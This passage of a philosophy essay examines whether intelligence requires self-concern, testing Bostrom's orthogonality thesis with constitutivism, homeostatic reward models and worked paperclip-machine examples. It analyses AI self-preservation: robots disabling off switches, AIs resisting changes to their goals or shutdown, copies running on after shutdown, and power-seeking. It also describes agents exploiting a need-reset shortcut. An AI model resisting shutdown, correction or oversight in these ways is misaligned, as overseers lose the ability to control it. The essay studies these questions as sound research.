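According to Dung, a critic of the thesis would have to show that an agent needs certain final goals to have or learn certain problem-solving abilities. Neither of the rationalist arguments Dung discusses is meant to show this, but the constitutive objection is. Dung's evidence for the thesis comes from reinforcement learning. Engineers can train a system to become excellent at collecting almost any reward, even a badly chosen one, and some game-playing programs have learned to score points by going in circles instead of playing the game as its designers intended. Dung leaves open whether such a wide choice of rewards could also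 produce a system able to handle many complex real-world tasks, where the problem of relevance is hardest.

### Rules that come with being an agent

Moral philosophers call their version of the idea that a capacity brings commitments with it constitutivism. Katsafanas (2018), in *Constitutivism about Practical Reasons*, describes it as the view that one can justify certain claims about what people ought to do by showing that agents commit themselves to those claims simply by acting. The usual comparison is with chess. Hanson (2024), in *How and When to be a Constitutivist*, says that part of what it is to play chess is that you should not miss a chance to checkmate your opponent.

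In *How We Can Be Free*, Korsgaard (2024) argues that nobody can act without conforming to two principles that Immanuel Kant described. The hypothetical imperative requires people to take the means to their ends, such as exercising if they want to be healthy. The categorical imperative requires them to act only on principles they could will as laws for everyone.

Pauer-Studer (2017), in *Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action*, explains how Korsgaard gets from agency to morality. A house needs walls and a roof because its purpose is to provide shelter, and people who ignore this aren't building a house. Similarly, an agent has to be something over and above its impulses that chooses which ones to act on. Korsgaard thinks no one can choose for a reason that applies to only one case, so every choice involves a general principle. She concludes that an agent must will its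 principles as universal laws.

If this is right, a paperclip maker that ignored morality would hardly count as an agent, but neither would wicked people. Korsgaard replies that agency comes in degrees and that acting badly is a defective form of agency but still agency, much as a shabby house is still a house. Pauer-Studer finds this strange, because people who do terrible things often plan them carefully and are not inwardly divided. The paperclip maker would be an extreme case of such undivided agency, since it has a single aim and never acts against it.

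Korsgaard's argument in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* is closer to the constitutive objection. She argues that the principle of taking the means to one's ends can't stand alone, because nothing requires people to take the means unless another principle directs them to adopt certain ends. The constitutive objection gives concern a role similar to that of this second principle. It holds that a being can reason about means only if something already matters to it.

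However, Korsgaard's argument is about what an agent is required to do. A machine that bought steel whenever it needed steel would be formidable whether or not anything required it to. The constitutive objection threatens the orthogonality thesis only if it is about what a machine is able to do.

### A machine that nobody calls intelligent

The philosopher David Enoch attacked constitutivism with an imaginary character called a shmagent. Ferrero (2009) quotes its speech in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*. Korsgaard would tell the shmagent that it can't be an agent without aiming to make itself a unified self. It answers that it is "perfectly happy being a shmagent", something very like an agent but without that aim. The rules of chess bind only people who have a reason to play. Enoch thinks the rules of agency likewise bind only those who have a reason to be agents, and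 that the rules can't supply that reason.

One can easily adapt this to machines. If intelligence requires concern by definition, then a machine without concern is not intelligent, however well it predicts and plans. But such a machine, which we could call "shmintelligent", might still design factories, outwit its owners and turn the solar system into paperclips. That danger is what made Bostrom's thesis worth arguing about, and it is the same whether or not we call the machine intelligent.

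Ferrero defends constitutivism by arguing that agency, unlike chess, is inescapable. Every other activity is a form of agency, and anyone who asks whether to be an agent is already weighing reasons, as agents do. Even a person considering suicide is reasoning as an agent about whether to stop being one. A shmagent who debates with constitutivists therefore undermines its own position. Hanson argues that Enoch's objection fails entirely against norms of belief and is much weaker against moral norms.

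These replies don't work against the shmintelligent machine, because it doesn't have to debate with anyone. Ferrero accepts that some things may be utterly indifferent to agency, and says only that their existence doesn't matter for his question of where norms get their authority, but it does matter for the orthogonality thesis, which is about what kinds of machine are possible.

A supporter of the constitutive objection can better reply that the shmintelligent machine wouldn't work, because without concern it couldn't tell which facts about factories and owners mattered to its plan. This is a claim about what the machine can do, not about what counts as intelligence. Korsgaard's house illustrates the difference. A cave can keep the rain off even if it lacks the walls and roof that a house must have, but an open field can't keep the rain off under any name. The constitutive objection threatens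 Bostrom's thesis only if it is a claim about what a machine without concern can do.

Understood this way, the objection no longer depends on what "intelligence" means, but a single system that found what was relevant in open-ended situations without any concern of its own would refute it.

Even if the objection is true, it may offer less protection than it seems to. A machine might fail at open-ended problems but still excel at a few very important ones. Dung notes that an AI could perhaps overpower humanity by being better at some strategically important things, without being superintelligent in general. Müller and Cannon, who reject the standard argument for existential risk, also conclude that highly capable instrumental AI could do very serious damage if people designed or used it badly.

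### Where the two limits would fall

A rationalist limit would apply only to agents that were intelligent enough to discover which goals are worth having and had already thought about the question. A machine might dismantle much of the planet before the limit took effect. A constitutive limit would have kept it from becoming that capable.

Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong with a way of picturing the rationalist limit, in which an agent's final goal is a point that moves whenever the agent revises the goal. The point could come to rest almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is true, but it always comes to rest at the goal that true morality prescribes if the Moral Realism Tall Order is true. Between these two possibilities, there could be a limited number of resting places. The constitutive objection is about where the point can start. If it is right, an intelligent agent couldn't begin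 with certain goals, but nothing would draw it from one of the remaining goals towards another.

The rationalist limit would favour morality, but it might still be bad for people. Häggström recalls a possibility Bostrom raised in *Superintelligence*. If pleasure is the only thing of value, a perfectly moral machine would have strong reasons to turn all the matter it could reach, including human brains, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Self-concern has no such connection with morality, since an agent that cares about its own survival can be kind, cruel or indifferent to others.

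The two objections can contradict each other. Suppose the right thing for a machine to do is to let its owners switch it off permanently. A rationalist expects a sufficiently intelligent machine to realise this and agree. On the strict survival reading, the machine couldn't agree, because it could value doing the right thing only as a means to survival. A critic of Bostrom who wants to use both objections therefore needs the looser reading, on which a mind that starts out caring about itself can come to care more about something else.

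| | Rationalist objection | Constitutive objection, on the survival reading |
|---|---|---|
| **When the limit applies** | At high intelligence, after the agent has reflected on its goals | Before the agent becomes highly intelligent |
| **Which goals it removes** | Goals that aren't worth pursuing, such as making paperclips for their own sake | Strict reading: every final goal except survival. Looser reading: no goal permanently, but the agent must have cared about itself first |
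| **Whether it favours morality** | Yes, if there are moral truths that intelligent agents can learn and must act on | No |
| **What would refute it** | A superb reasoner that understood ethics and went on making paperclips | A system without self-concern that could tell what was relevant in open-ended situations |

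## Self-concern as one final goal among others

If every capable mind values its continued existence as an end in itself, it may still want other things too. The orthogonality thesis then depends on whether self-concern limits what those other things can be. A model from neuroscience helps answer this by turning a body's needs into rewards, which one can add to a reward for anything else.

### Turning needs into rewards

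An animal has to keep its temperature, blood sugar and many other variables within narrow limits, a process called homeostasis. Theories of reinforcement learning explain how an animal learns to get more reward, but not why food is rewarding. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) proposed that an outcome is rewarding if it brings the body closer to its ideal state.

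In their model, each variable has a set point, which is its ideal value. The animal's drive is the distance between its current state and its set points:

D = (Σ<sub>i</sub> |s<sub>i</sub> − h<sub>i</sub>|<sup>n</sup>)<sup>1/m</sup>,

where h<sub>i</sub> is the current value of variable i, s<sub>i</sub> is its set point, and n and m determine how steeply the drive grows. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

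r = D<sub>before</sub> − D<sub>after</sub>.

A glass of water is therefore rewarding to a thirsty animal. Once the animal has drunk enough, another glass takes it past the set point and the reward becomes negative.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that maximizes this reward also keeps its body as close as possible to its set points, provided that later rewards count for less than earlier ones. Without this discounting, a later fall in drive would fully offset any earlier rise, so the animal could nearly starve without reducing its total reward, as long as it ate in the end.

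The model's equations describe how an agent behaves when its own condition matters to it to varying degrees, which is enough to work out what else the agent could want. They don't show whether a computer running them would have any concern for itself, and on the metabolic reading it would not.

### A machine with two final goals

Suppose a machine needs only energy, with a set point of 10 units. If n and m are both 1, its drive is the number of units it is short. Each hour it can either recharge, which adds up to 3 units but never takes it above 10, or spend 1 unit making 20 paperclips. It values each paperclip for its own sake at 0.11, so an hour's output is worth 2.2. It looks only one hour ahead and picks the option with the higher total.

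| Energy | Value of making paperclips | Value of recharging | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 − 1 = 1.2 | 0 | Make paperclips |
| 9 | 2.2 − 1 = 1.2 | 1 | Make paperclips |
| 8 | 2.2 − 1 = 1.2 | 2 | Recharge |

Recharging at 8 takes the machine back to 10, so it makes 40 paperclips every three hours. It recharges because being short of energy is bad by its own standard, not to make more paperclips later. It never looks far enough ahead to see that recharging leads to more paperclips.

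If the machine counted grains of sand or served meals instead, with the same energy use and value per item, every number in the table would stay the same, and it would count 40 grains or serve 40 meals every three hours. The second goal affects the pattern only through how much energy an hour's work takes and how much the machine values the result. The machine would never do work that took 4 units of energy an hour and was worth only 2.2 to it. Self-concern therefore discourages goals that wear the agent out, but a machine that valued the same work at 6 would still do it.

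A machine that planned further ahead, without discounting, would keep working at 8 and recharge at 7, when it could use all 3 units. It would make 60 paperclips every four hours. Over each cycle its drive would rise by 3 and fall by 3, so the energy rewards would cancel out and only the paperclips would affect which plan was best.

The calculation depends on a machine being able to value paperclips for their own sake. On the strict survival reading it can't, and the calculation doesn't show otherwise. But if the machine can have a second final goal, its need for energy gives it no reason to prefer paperclips to sand.

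In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents that had both needs and a separate task. In one puzzle, the agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and it also had three growing needs that it could relieve by seeing new views, grasping objects and opening doors. The agents learned to solve the puzzle in 71 of 80 training runs. When Metoyer added an action that reset all three needs at once, they learned to solve it in only 2 of 80.

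The needs and the task did not really conflict. An agent can never collect more relief than the drive it starts with, which was 0.75 in this experiment. Each of the 200 layouts that Metoyer checked had a plan that solved the puzzle and earned more than that in total. The best plans used the reset once or twice and then reached the goal. When each reset carried a penalty of 0.1, the agents learned to solve the puzzle in every run. A need can evidently stop an agent from learning to pursue another goal even when the agent could easily satisfy both.

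### Present, weighty or overriding

If the machine valued each paperclip at 0.25, an hour's output would be worth 5, or 4 after subtracting the lost energy. Recharging is never worth more than 3, so the machine would make 200 paperclips in ten hours and then stop for good. It would still have self-concern as a final goal, but making paperclips would always outweigh it.

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) notes that when designers of machine learning systems add several objectives together, one of them often dominates, depending on the weights. Similarly, Thorstad (2026) points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that an agent may have goals that conflict with self-preservation, such as respecting people's wishes, so one can't predict whether it will protect itself without knowing all its goals and how it weighs them.

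Self-concern can have three strengths. It is *present* if the agent values its own existence at all for its own sake. It is *weighty* if only a large gain in something else can outweigh it, and *overriding* if nothing can.

The weight can vary. Keramati and Gutkin's model fits animals better when n > m > 1, because food is then worth more to a hungrier animal. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive of a machine with one need is the square of its shortfall. At 8 units of energy, making paperclips would raise the drive from 4 to 9, while recharging would reduce it from 4 to 0. The machine that values paperclips at 0.25 would now recharge in time. It would run out of energy only if it valued each paperclip at more than 3.20, compared with 0.20 when the drive was the shortfall itself.

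Overriding self-concern would leave an agent's other goals little influence. Almost everything an agent does affects its chance of survival a little, so if it always chose the safer option, however small the difference, its wish for paperclips would only decide between equally safe options. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) discusses the opposite design, an AI whose primary goal is to be shut down and whose secondary goal is to be helpful. The secondary goal has an effect only because the designers make the primary one hard to reach. Similarly, an agent that put survival first would act on its other goals only when it could do nothing more to make itself safer.

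Self-concern could also override other goals only when the agent's risk of death would otherwise exceed some limit, leaving the agent free to pursue those goals the rest of the time. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) describes each of an animal's drives this way, as "a constraint to satisfy, not a quantity to maximize". For example, an animal gathers food while keeping its risk within a survival budget.

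Suppose the budget is a 1% risk of death per day, and a day's foraging carries a 2% risk. The animal can't forage every day, but it could toss a coin each morning and forage only on heads, reducing the risk to 1%. Hamidi and Deacon point out that no single reward can represent a goal like this, because an agent that maximises a single reward always has a best plan that doesn't need a coin. A limit is therefore different from a very heavy weight. But the animal can still gather as much food as the limit allows, and a machine with the same limit could do the same with paperclips.

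The table shows which agents each strength would exclude, with overriding self-concern understood as a limit of this kind.

| | Present | Weighty | Overriding |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Values only paperclips** | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| **Also values its existence, but would dismantle itself to make a few more paperclips** | Possible | Excluded | Excluded |
| **Also values its existence, but would give it up to save a city** | Possible | Possible | Excluded |
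| **Makes paperclips without end whenever this is safe** | Possible | Possible | Possible |

The first row, inclusion, requires only that every intelligent agent have survival among its final goals. The second and third rows rule out some rankings of survival against other goals, but an agent can still want paperclips, sand or the safety of a city. A goal that directly opposes survival is a harder case.

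### A machine that wants to be switched off

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose, as a safety measure, building AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down. Designers would block the AI's access to its off switch, for example by locking the switch in a safe with a cryptographic code, and offer to open the safe once the AI had completed certain tasks. The AI would have to do this work for people unless it could crack the code, in which case it would switch itself off instead of using its skill to do harm.

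If every capable mind has self-concern as a final goal, an AI whose *only* final goal is to be shut down can't be highly intelligent. But an AI could coherently value both its existence and its shutdown by weighing one against the other. Suppose that each hour of existence is worth 1 to it, that being shut down is worth 100, and that each hour of delay takes 2% off the value of shutdown. By waiting an hour the AI would gain 1 and lose 2, so it shuts itself down as soon as it can.

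If an AI valued an hour of existence at 1 and shutdown at 100, and an hour's delay reduced the value of shutdown by only 0.5%, it would gain 1 by waiting and lose 0.5. The same would be true an hour later, so it would never press the switch. Even a little self-concern can therefore keep an AI from ever acting on its wish to be shut down, but it doesn't make the wish impossible.

Thorstad discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Given six assumptions about how an agent chooses, the agent will try to prevent or cause its own shutdown, depending on whether it prefers what will happen if it stays on or if it is off. Like the death-seeking planner of Martin and colleagues, Thornley's agent is given its options. The theorem therefore suggests that a wish to stop existing is consistent, but not that a limited mind could have it without self-concern.

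A capable agent could act on a wish for its own permanent shutdown unless its self-concern overrode that wish. Such an agent may not last, however. Goldstein and Robinson's barriers are meant to keep the AI running until it has done something useful.

The barriers fail if the AI is precarious enough to shut itself down by neglect. The paperclip machine could do so by working for ten hours without recharging, even if its off switch were in a safe. On the metabolic reading, every intelligent agent has to work to stay in existence, so one that wanted to stop existing could neglect itself, and nobody could use shutdown as a reward. An AI in a data centre can't neglect itself like this, because the staff keep the power on. Goldstein and Robinson's proposal therefore suits machines that can't be intelligent on the metabolic reading.

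The AI's goal might also change. Goldstein and Robinson mention that an AI able to change its own goals could lose its wish to be shut down, and Conitzer worries that it might come to care about self-preservation for its own sake. If finding what is relevant always involved self-concern, that concern might well grow stronger with use. But Conitzer's worry is more general, since he also imagines the AI coming to care about learning, or about the welfare of other AIs. Goldstein and Robinson also note, however, that the AI may resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal, because without that goal it would be less likely to be shut down.

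An agent that wants to die may also keep that goal after years of failing. Martin and colleagues prove that the longer AIXI survives, the more confident it becomes that it will go on surviving, regardless of the true danger. But it may still believe that some action it hasn't tried would kill it. A version of AIXI that wanted to die could therefore come to doubt that its present course will kill it and still look for another way to die.

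Some AIs might want to be shut down only for a while. Goldstein and Robinson point out that such an AI might set up defences before it went to "sleep", so that nobody could disable it permanently. With good enough defences, its goal would be compatible with even overriding self-concern. Self-concern therefore conflicts only with goals that require the agent's destruction, such as permanent shutdown.

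### Could self-concern change the form of every goal?

A more promising argument is that goals are limited in their form. An animal has many bodily needs, it can satisfy each of them, and too much of something is often as bad as too little. If a mind first learns to want things through such needs, perhaps it wants everything in the same way, so that it might want enough paperclips but never as many as possible.

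Heylighen takes a similar view, citing the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who showed that achieving a goal means keeping many connected variables within desirable limits rather than maximising a single quantity. Heylighen adds that competing values in living things prevent one another from leading to extreme solutions. If every capable mind had to balance competing values this way, Bostrom's paperclip maker would be impossible even with self-concern added, and so would a machine that calculated the digits of pi for ever.

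But the machine that makes 40 paperclips every three hours has a need of exactly this form alongside a goal with no limit. Its need for energy interrupts paperclip production for one hour in three. Over a year of 8,760 hours, the machine would still make 116,800 paperclips. Further needs, for repairs or cooling, would take up more of its time without making it want fewer paperclips.

Under Metoyer's cap on relief, the total reward the machine gets from energy can't exceed the drive it started with, however long it runs, while the reward from paperclips keeps adding up. If the machine starts fully charged, that drive is zero. Hamidi and Deacon also accept that having many drives doesn't by itself rule out a single overall reward. In their view, the form of the drives rules it out, and the paperclip goal doesn't share that form.

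The form would spread only if the paperclips became part of the drive. Suppose the machine also has a set point of five batches of paperclips in a bin, and combines its two shortfalls in Keramati and Gutkin's formula with n = 4 and m = 2. If it is fully charged and the bin is empty, adding the first batch reduces the drive from 25 to 16, a reward of 9 before counting the energy used. If it is 5 units short of energy, the same batch reduces the drive from about 35.4 to 29.7, a reward of 5.7. Keramati and Gutkin designed the formula to have this effect because hungry animals lose interest in other things. Once the bin is full, another batch increases the drive.

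In this version, the machine wants only so many paperclips, and wants them less when it is low on energy. But it does so because the example made paperclips part of the drive, and it isn't clear why every mind would have to be built that way. Hamidi and Deacon attribute the form of bodily drives to the lethal limits of physiological variables. An animal can die of too much heat as well as too little, but a machine need not harm itself by making a trillion paperclips.

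Defenders of this reply would therefore have to show that a mind can value something only through the same process that regulates its body. Keramati and Gutkin's model explains how bodily needs produce rewards, but it leaves open whether other things could be rewarding in a different way.

Even a set point might not stop the machine. Goldstein and Robinson describe a problem they call entrenchment, in which an AI wants at least a thousand paperclips and tries to make its success as likely as possible. After making a million, it might be 99.999% sure that it had succeeded, but it would carry on because making more could make it slightly surer. If it wanted exactly a thousand, it would have no reason to make more, but it might keep counting them.

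To avoid this, the machine would also need a goal it could meet without being certain of the result. *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* describes agents whose goal is to make the expected value of some quantity equal a target. If the target is a thousand paperclips, a plan expected to produce a thousand meets the goal, even if the actual number could be 990 or 1,010. The agent would then gain nothing by recounting them.

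Suppose self-concern did all this, and every capable mind wanted only a limited amount of anything and accepted less than complete certainty. This would rule out making as many paperclips as possible and calculating pi for ever, two of Bostrom's three examples of strange goals. His third example is counting the grains of sand on Boracay, a small island in the Philippines. The number of grains is enormous but finite, so a machine with only bounded goals could still devote itself to counting them, stopping to recharge when its energy ran low.

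## Self-preservation as only a means to other goals

The machine that planned several hours ahead recharged once every four hours, and over each cycle its rewards for energy cancelled out. If it valued only paperclips, it would still recharge just as often in the long run, because it can't make paperclips with a flat battery. It wouldn't need to value itself to do this. If a capable mind needs no more self-concern than this, that need is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, since almost any goal gives a machine a reason to keep its battery charged.

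### Why a coffee robot would guard its off switch

In a short conference talk published as *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) explained why his chess-playing machine would protect itself. An intelligent system, in his sense, takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, so it has to compare the futures those actions could lead to. The machine wins no more games in a future where someone has unplugged it, so it ranks that future very low and acts to avoid it.

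*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) adds that the machine would strengthen its body and store its data in several places. According to *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016), Omohundro's nine-year-old nephew easily understood this logic and could explain it to his friends, while some adults in Omohundro's audiences stood up, red in the face, to object.

Russell's version, which Cannon quotes at length, is about a robot that has to fetch coffee. The robot will fail if someone switches it off on the way, so its task gives it a reason to disable its off switch. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". He concludes that designers don't need to build in self-preservation, because nearly any definite objective will produce it.

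Bostrom specifies more carefully when survival is useful to an agent. The agent's final goal must extend some way into the future, and the agent must be able to advance that goal by continuing to exist. He treats survival as one case of instrumental convergence, the claim that certain things would help with a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His other cases are keeping the same final goals, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources. Omohundro calls such tendencies drives, but Bostrom finds the word misleading because it suggests an urge that an agent might resist by willpower. The coffee robot can have a reason to preserve itself without any urge to live, as long as it recognizes that getting the coffee depends on its survival.

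This offers a simple reply to the claim that relevance requires self-concern. The robot's battery, its off switch and a wet patch on the stairs matter to it, and the colour of the stairs does not. It is concerned for itself because it wants to deliver coffee, and it would be concerned in much the same way if it wanted to deliver poison. If relevance requires only this kind of self-concern, the requirement doesn't narrow the choice of final goals.

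### What the robot has to notice first

Russell says that the robot will understand the danger of the off switch if it is sufficiently intelligent. Cannon points to conditions of this kind as places where writers on AI take intelligence for granted. The robot has to reach the conclusion that no coffee will arrive if someone presses the switch, which is only one of countless true statements about the office. It is also true that the coffee will arrive as usual if someone moves the stapler. An enactivist can argue that the robot could not find the right statement without already having a sense of what matters:

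1. The robot cares about its survival only because it has worked out that the coffee depends on it.
2. To work this out, it had to pick out the few facts that bear on the coffee.
3. Picking out relevant facts requires concern.
4. The robot could not have used its concern for survival to do this, because it did not have that concern yet.
5. Therefore, some other concern must have come first.

Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised AI research for decades, found a problem in programs that used frames, which are stored descriptions of typical situations with the usual details filled in. A program can use a frame for offices only if it recognises that it is in an office, which would require another frame. Dreyfus called this "a regress of frames for recognizing relevant frames for recognizing relevant facts". Jaeger and colleagues find a regress of the same form in rules of thumb.

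If premise 3 is true, the argument defeats the simplest form of the reply, because a concern for survival that the robot derives from its goal can't be the source of its whole sense of relevance. But the conclusion leaves open what the first concern is about. The robot wanted to deliver coffee before it reasoned about anything, and it did not derive that goal from another one. If the regress has to end in a standard that the agent did not reason its way to, the goal of delivering coffee or making paperclips can end it as well as survival can. An enactivist who wants to rule out such goals has to add that only survival can end the regress, which is what the argument was supposed to show.

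The goal of survival faces the same regress. Dennett's robot R1 had no task except to fend for itself, and it still wheeled out the bomb. Enactivists would answer that a living thing's self-concern is not a goal it reasons from. A bacterium swims towards sugar without inferring that sugar will keep it alive. That is a fair description of the bacterium, but on this account the regress ends because the bacterium can respond without reasoning. A robot might also have responses that require no reasoning and help it deliver coffee.

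Another way to exclude the robot is to redefine the problem. Kiverstein and colleagues (2022) return to the ownership reading by treating the frame problem and the problem of relevance as the problem of how to engineer agents that are the source of their own values, needs and goals. A robot whose owner told it to fetch coffee would not be such an agent, but it might still be very good at noticing the off switch.

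### Could habits stop the regress?

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein showed that rules can't explain all recognition. *Dreyfus Class Presentation 1/26/98* (1998), a set of notes for a university class, illustrates his argument with plants. A rule for recognising plants might mention leaves, bark, green and oval. To apply it, you would need rules for recognising a leaf, and more rules for whatever those rules mentioned. Since this can't go on for ever, people must recognise some things without rules. The notes raise the question of why plants couldn't be among them.

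One could say the same about the coffee robot. Suppose that its designers train it on 100,000 errands and strengthen whatever patterns of attention came before a successful delivery. In the early errands, it often runs out of power in a corridor, so training strengthens the habit of checking the battery gauge. After enough errands, the robot notices a low battery as soon as it sets off, without having to deduce from the nature of coffee that batteries matter or search through facts about staplers. Training has already sorted relevant facts from irrelevant ones, as natural selection did for the bacterium's fifty chemicals, but by the standard of delivering coffee.

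Dreyfus's diagnosis fits this reply quite well. According to Wheeler's *Cognition in Context* (2008), Dreyfus thought the frame problem arose partly because researchers assumed that representations guide intelligent behaviour. If that is the mistake, the remedy is skill that doesn't depend on consulting representations. Cannon also notes that Thompson's definition of sense-making as skilful know-how in action resembles Dreyfus's idea of coping. It takes a further argument to show that only a being that cares about its survival can have such skill.

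Habits are formed in the past, so a robot trained in offices may not notice what matters on a submarine. This is a weakness here because the concern claim is about open-ended situations. Having something at stake doesn't by itself reveal a danger, though enactivists could say it helps a living thing do better in a strange place. People care about staying alive as much as any creature does, but they can't notice carbon monoxide without a detector, because it has no smell and their ancestors rarely had to deal with it. Self-concern explains why they buy a detector once they know about the gas, but a robot that wanted to keep delivering coffee to them would also have a reason to buy one.

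Self-concern might instead help by making an agent revise habits that have stopped working. An animal that goes hungry in a new forest will try new foods. But the robot can also detect that its habits have failed when the coffee doesn't arrive. Neither the animal nor the robot can learn from an error that destroys it, so both have to learn about such errors from what happened to others.

### Self-concern as a stage of learning

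A defender of the survival reading could retreat to its looser, developmental version, which says that a mind needs self-concern only while it is learning what matters. A young machine with a fragile body would learn about stairs, fire and strangers because they could damage it. Once it was competent, its designers could remove all or nearly all of its self-concern and have it make paperclips.

Minds sometimes outgrow what they started with. Bostrom mentions people who decide to have a child and expect to love it for its own sake, though they don't particularly like children yet. He also describes the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests the part of its brain that it needed only to find the rock. On the developmental view, a mind similarly needs self-concern to acquire a sense of relevance but can then use that sense without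 self-concern.

Thompson's account of life suggests that self-preservation is more than a means to other goals. In a passage that Cannon quotes, Thompson writes that an organism's concern is to keep going, "to affirm and reaffirm itself in the face of imminent not-being". This concern is part of everything the organism does, so a mind that lost it should lose its sense of relevance too. People who plan to end their lives can still tell which facts bear on the plan, but they are weaker evidence against this view than they first appear, because they have not lost every kind of self-concern. They still feel hunger and pain, and they still pull their hands away from a hot stove.

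An intermediate possibility is that a machine without self-concern might keep the skills it had but be slow to learn new ones. For example, it would run a familiar factory well but struggle to run a mine it had never seen. One could test this by removing self-concern from one of two copies of a trained machine and comparing how quickly they learned a new job.

If the skills last, the developmental version rules out almost none of the combinations on Bostrom's graph, because his thesis is about which minds could exist, not how they develop. It would still count against Yudkowsky's strong form of the thesis, since building a pure paperclip maker would take extra steps. But copying weakens even this developmental requirement. Once designers had one competent machine without self-concern, they could copy its program as often as they liked, and each copy would be intelligent from the moment it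 started running without ever having cared about itself.

If the machine valued its survival, it might resist the change because it would expect its altered self to take more risks. Bostrom thinks agents generally have reason to protect their final goals, but *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require this, because an agent that has given up a goal isn't neglecting the means to anything it still wants. A machine could therefore drop its self-concern without making a mistake about means and ends. Bostrom also allows that an agent could delete part of its goals if storing that part took more resources than it was likely to be worth, and a machine in a very safe building might delete its self-concern for this reason.

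### When the two kinds of self-concern lead to different actions

Most of the time, a machine that values survival only as a means behaves like one that also values it for its own sake. Both charge their batteries and stay away from cliffs. They behave differently when surviving no longer helps with the machine's other goal.

Suppose a paperclip-making machine could make another 1,000 paperclips itself, or let engineers use its parts in a newer model that would make 1,200. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* explains self-preservation by saying that an advanced AI will probably be the best entity to achieve its own goals. In this case the newer model would make more paperclips, so a machine that wanted only paperclips would hand over its parts. A machine that also valued its own existence would do so only if it valued the extra 200 paperclips more.

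But the first machine also has to trust the new model. Omohundro argues that systems will usually want to preserve themselves even when they have copies, because each is surest of its own commitment to the goal. Suppose the paperclip maker thinks there is an 80% chance that the newer model shares its goal, and that otherwise the newer model will make no paperclips. It can then expect 960 paperclips from the newer model, fewer than it would make itself, so it will refuse. It agrees only if the chance is above about 83%. An observer who didn't know about these doubts might think the machine valued survival for its own sake.

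Bostrom points out that software agents can copy themselves and switch bodies, so the survival of one particular body may matter little to them. He suggests that it might be better to count some of these agents by their final goals than by their bodies or memories, in which case keeping the same goal would be an important part of surviving. If a thousand exact copies are making paperclips and there is enough steel for only nine hundred, a copy that values its survival only as a means to making paperclips has no objection to being among the hundred that stop. A copy that values its survival for its own sake might care about its particular machine, or be content if any copy continued, depending on what it counts as itself.

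Copies also make an AI's behaviour harder to interpret. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) warn in *AGI Safety Literature Review* that an AI could run copies of its code on other machines, and that these might keep running after someone shut down the original. An AI that did not resist shutdown might therefore be relying on its copies to achieve its goals.

A deadline separates the two kinds of self-concern more clearly. Suppose a robot's only goal is to deliver one cup of coffee by nine o'clock tomorrow. Until then, it has good reason to avoid being switched off. After nine, if it has delivered the coffee, Bostrom's argument no longer applies, because the goal doesn't extend beyond that time. The robot might stay on to check that it had delivered the coffee, but if it was certain, it would have no reason to resist shutdown. A robot with even a little final self-concern would still have a reason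 to resist, even if it was certain that it had delivered the coffee.

Some goals require the agent's destruction. A probe whose only goal is to send back readings from deep inside Jupiter will dive in, even though the pressure will crush it. A probe that also values its own existence will dive only if it values the readings more.

| Situation | Survival is only a means | Survival is also a final goal |
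|---|---|---|
| **A better successor with the same goal** | Gives way if it trusts the successor enough | Gives way only if the gain outweighs its own existence |
| **Many exact copies** | Accepts the loss of any copy the work can spare | Depends on whether it counts a copy as itself |
| **A goal that ends tomorrow** | Has no reason to continue afterwards | Still has a reason to continue |
| **A goal best served by self-sacrifice** | Sacrifices itself | Sacrifices itself only if the goal outweighs its existence |

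A machine that valued its existence very slightly would behave as in the middle column in most of these cases, because its other goal would nearly always outweigh its survival. The deadline case is the best test because no other goal remains after nine o'clock to outweigh survival. If a highly capable robot with no copies elsewhere were indifferent to shutdown at that point, its indifference would be strong evidence against the survival reading.

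### Do most goals give a reason to survive?

Omohundro and Russell assume that nearly every goal makes survival worth pursuing. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow argues that this conflates the claim that having something, such as money or power, would help most agents with the claim that it would be rational for them to pursue it. Gallow would probably benefit from being a billionaire but is unlikely to try to become one, because the wealth isn't worth the time it would take.

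To test the second claim, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia with randomly chosen desires. Each way the world could turn out gets a random score for how well it would satisfy Sia. All outcomes have the same expected score, high scores are as likely as equally low ones, and knowing one score gives no information about the rest. Gallow proves that in a single choice between two acts, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either, even if one keeps Sia running and the other destroys it.

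Gallow does find some biases. Sia is more likely to choose acts with predictable results, but this needn't favour survival, since a disruptive new agent may make the world less predictable. Sia also tends to preserve its desires, at least in many simple cases, and to prefer choices that lead to more choices later.

This last tendency can favour staying alive, but Gallow shows that it can also favour danger. Suppose shutdown leads to one outcome, while staying on lets Sia choose among three others. If the scores for all four outcomes come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the best, so Sia stays on with probability three in four. In another example, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Sia is much more likely to play than to take the safe option because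 so many plans begin with pulling the trigger.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends instrumental convergence. An earlier paper, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved that most reward functions favour keeping options open in environments with certain symmetries, including many where the agent can be destroyed. Tarsney uses a more general model, which defines an agent's power as the set of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about. If one option offers every distribution that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first option extends this set in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

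Tarsney applies this to survival. A dead agent can bring about only what would happen without it. A living agent could, with some idealisation, bring about the same thing by doing nothing, and it also has other options. So survival always gives an agent at least as much power as death, and typically more in every direction.

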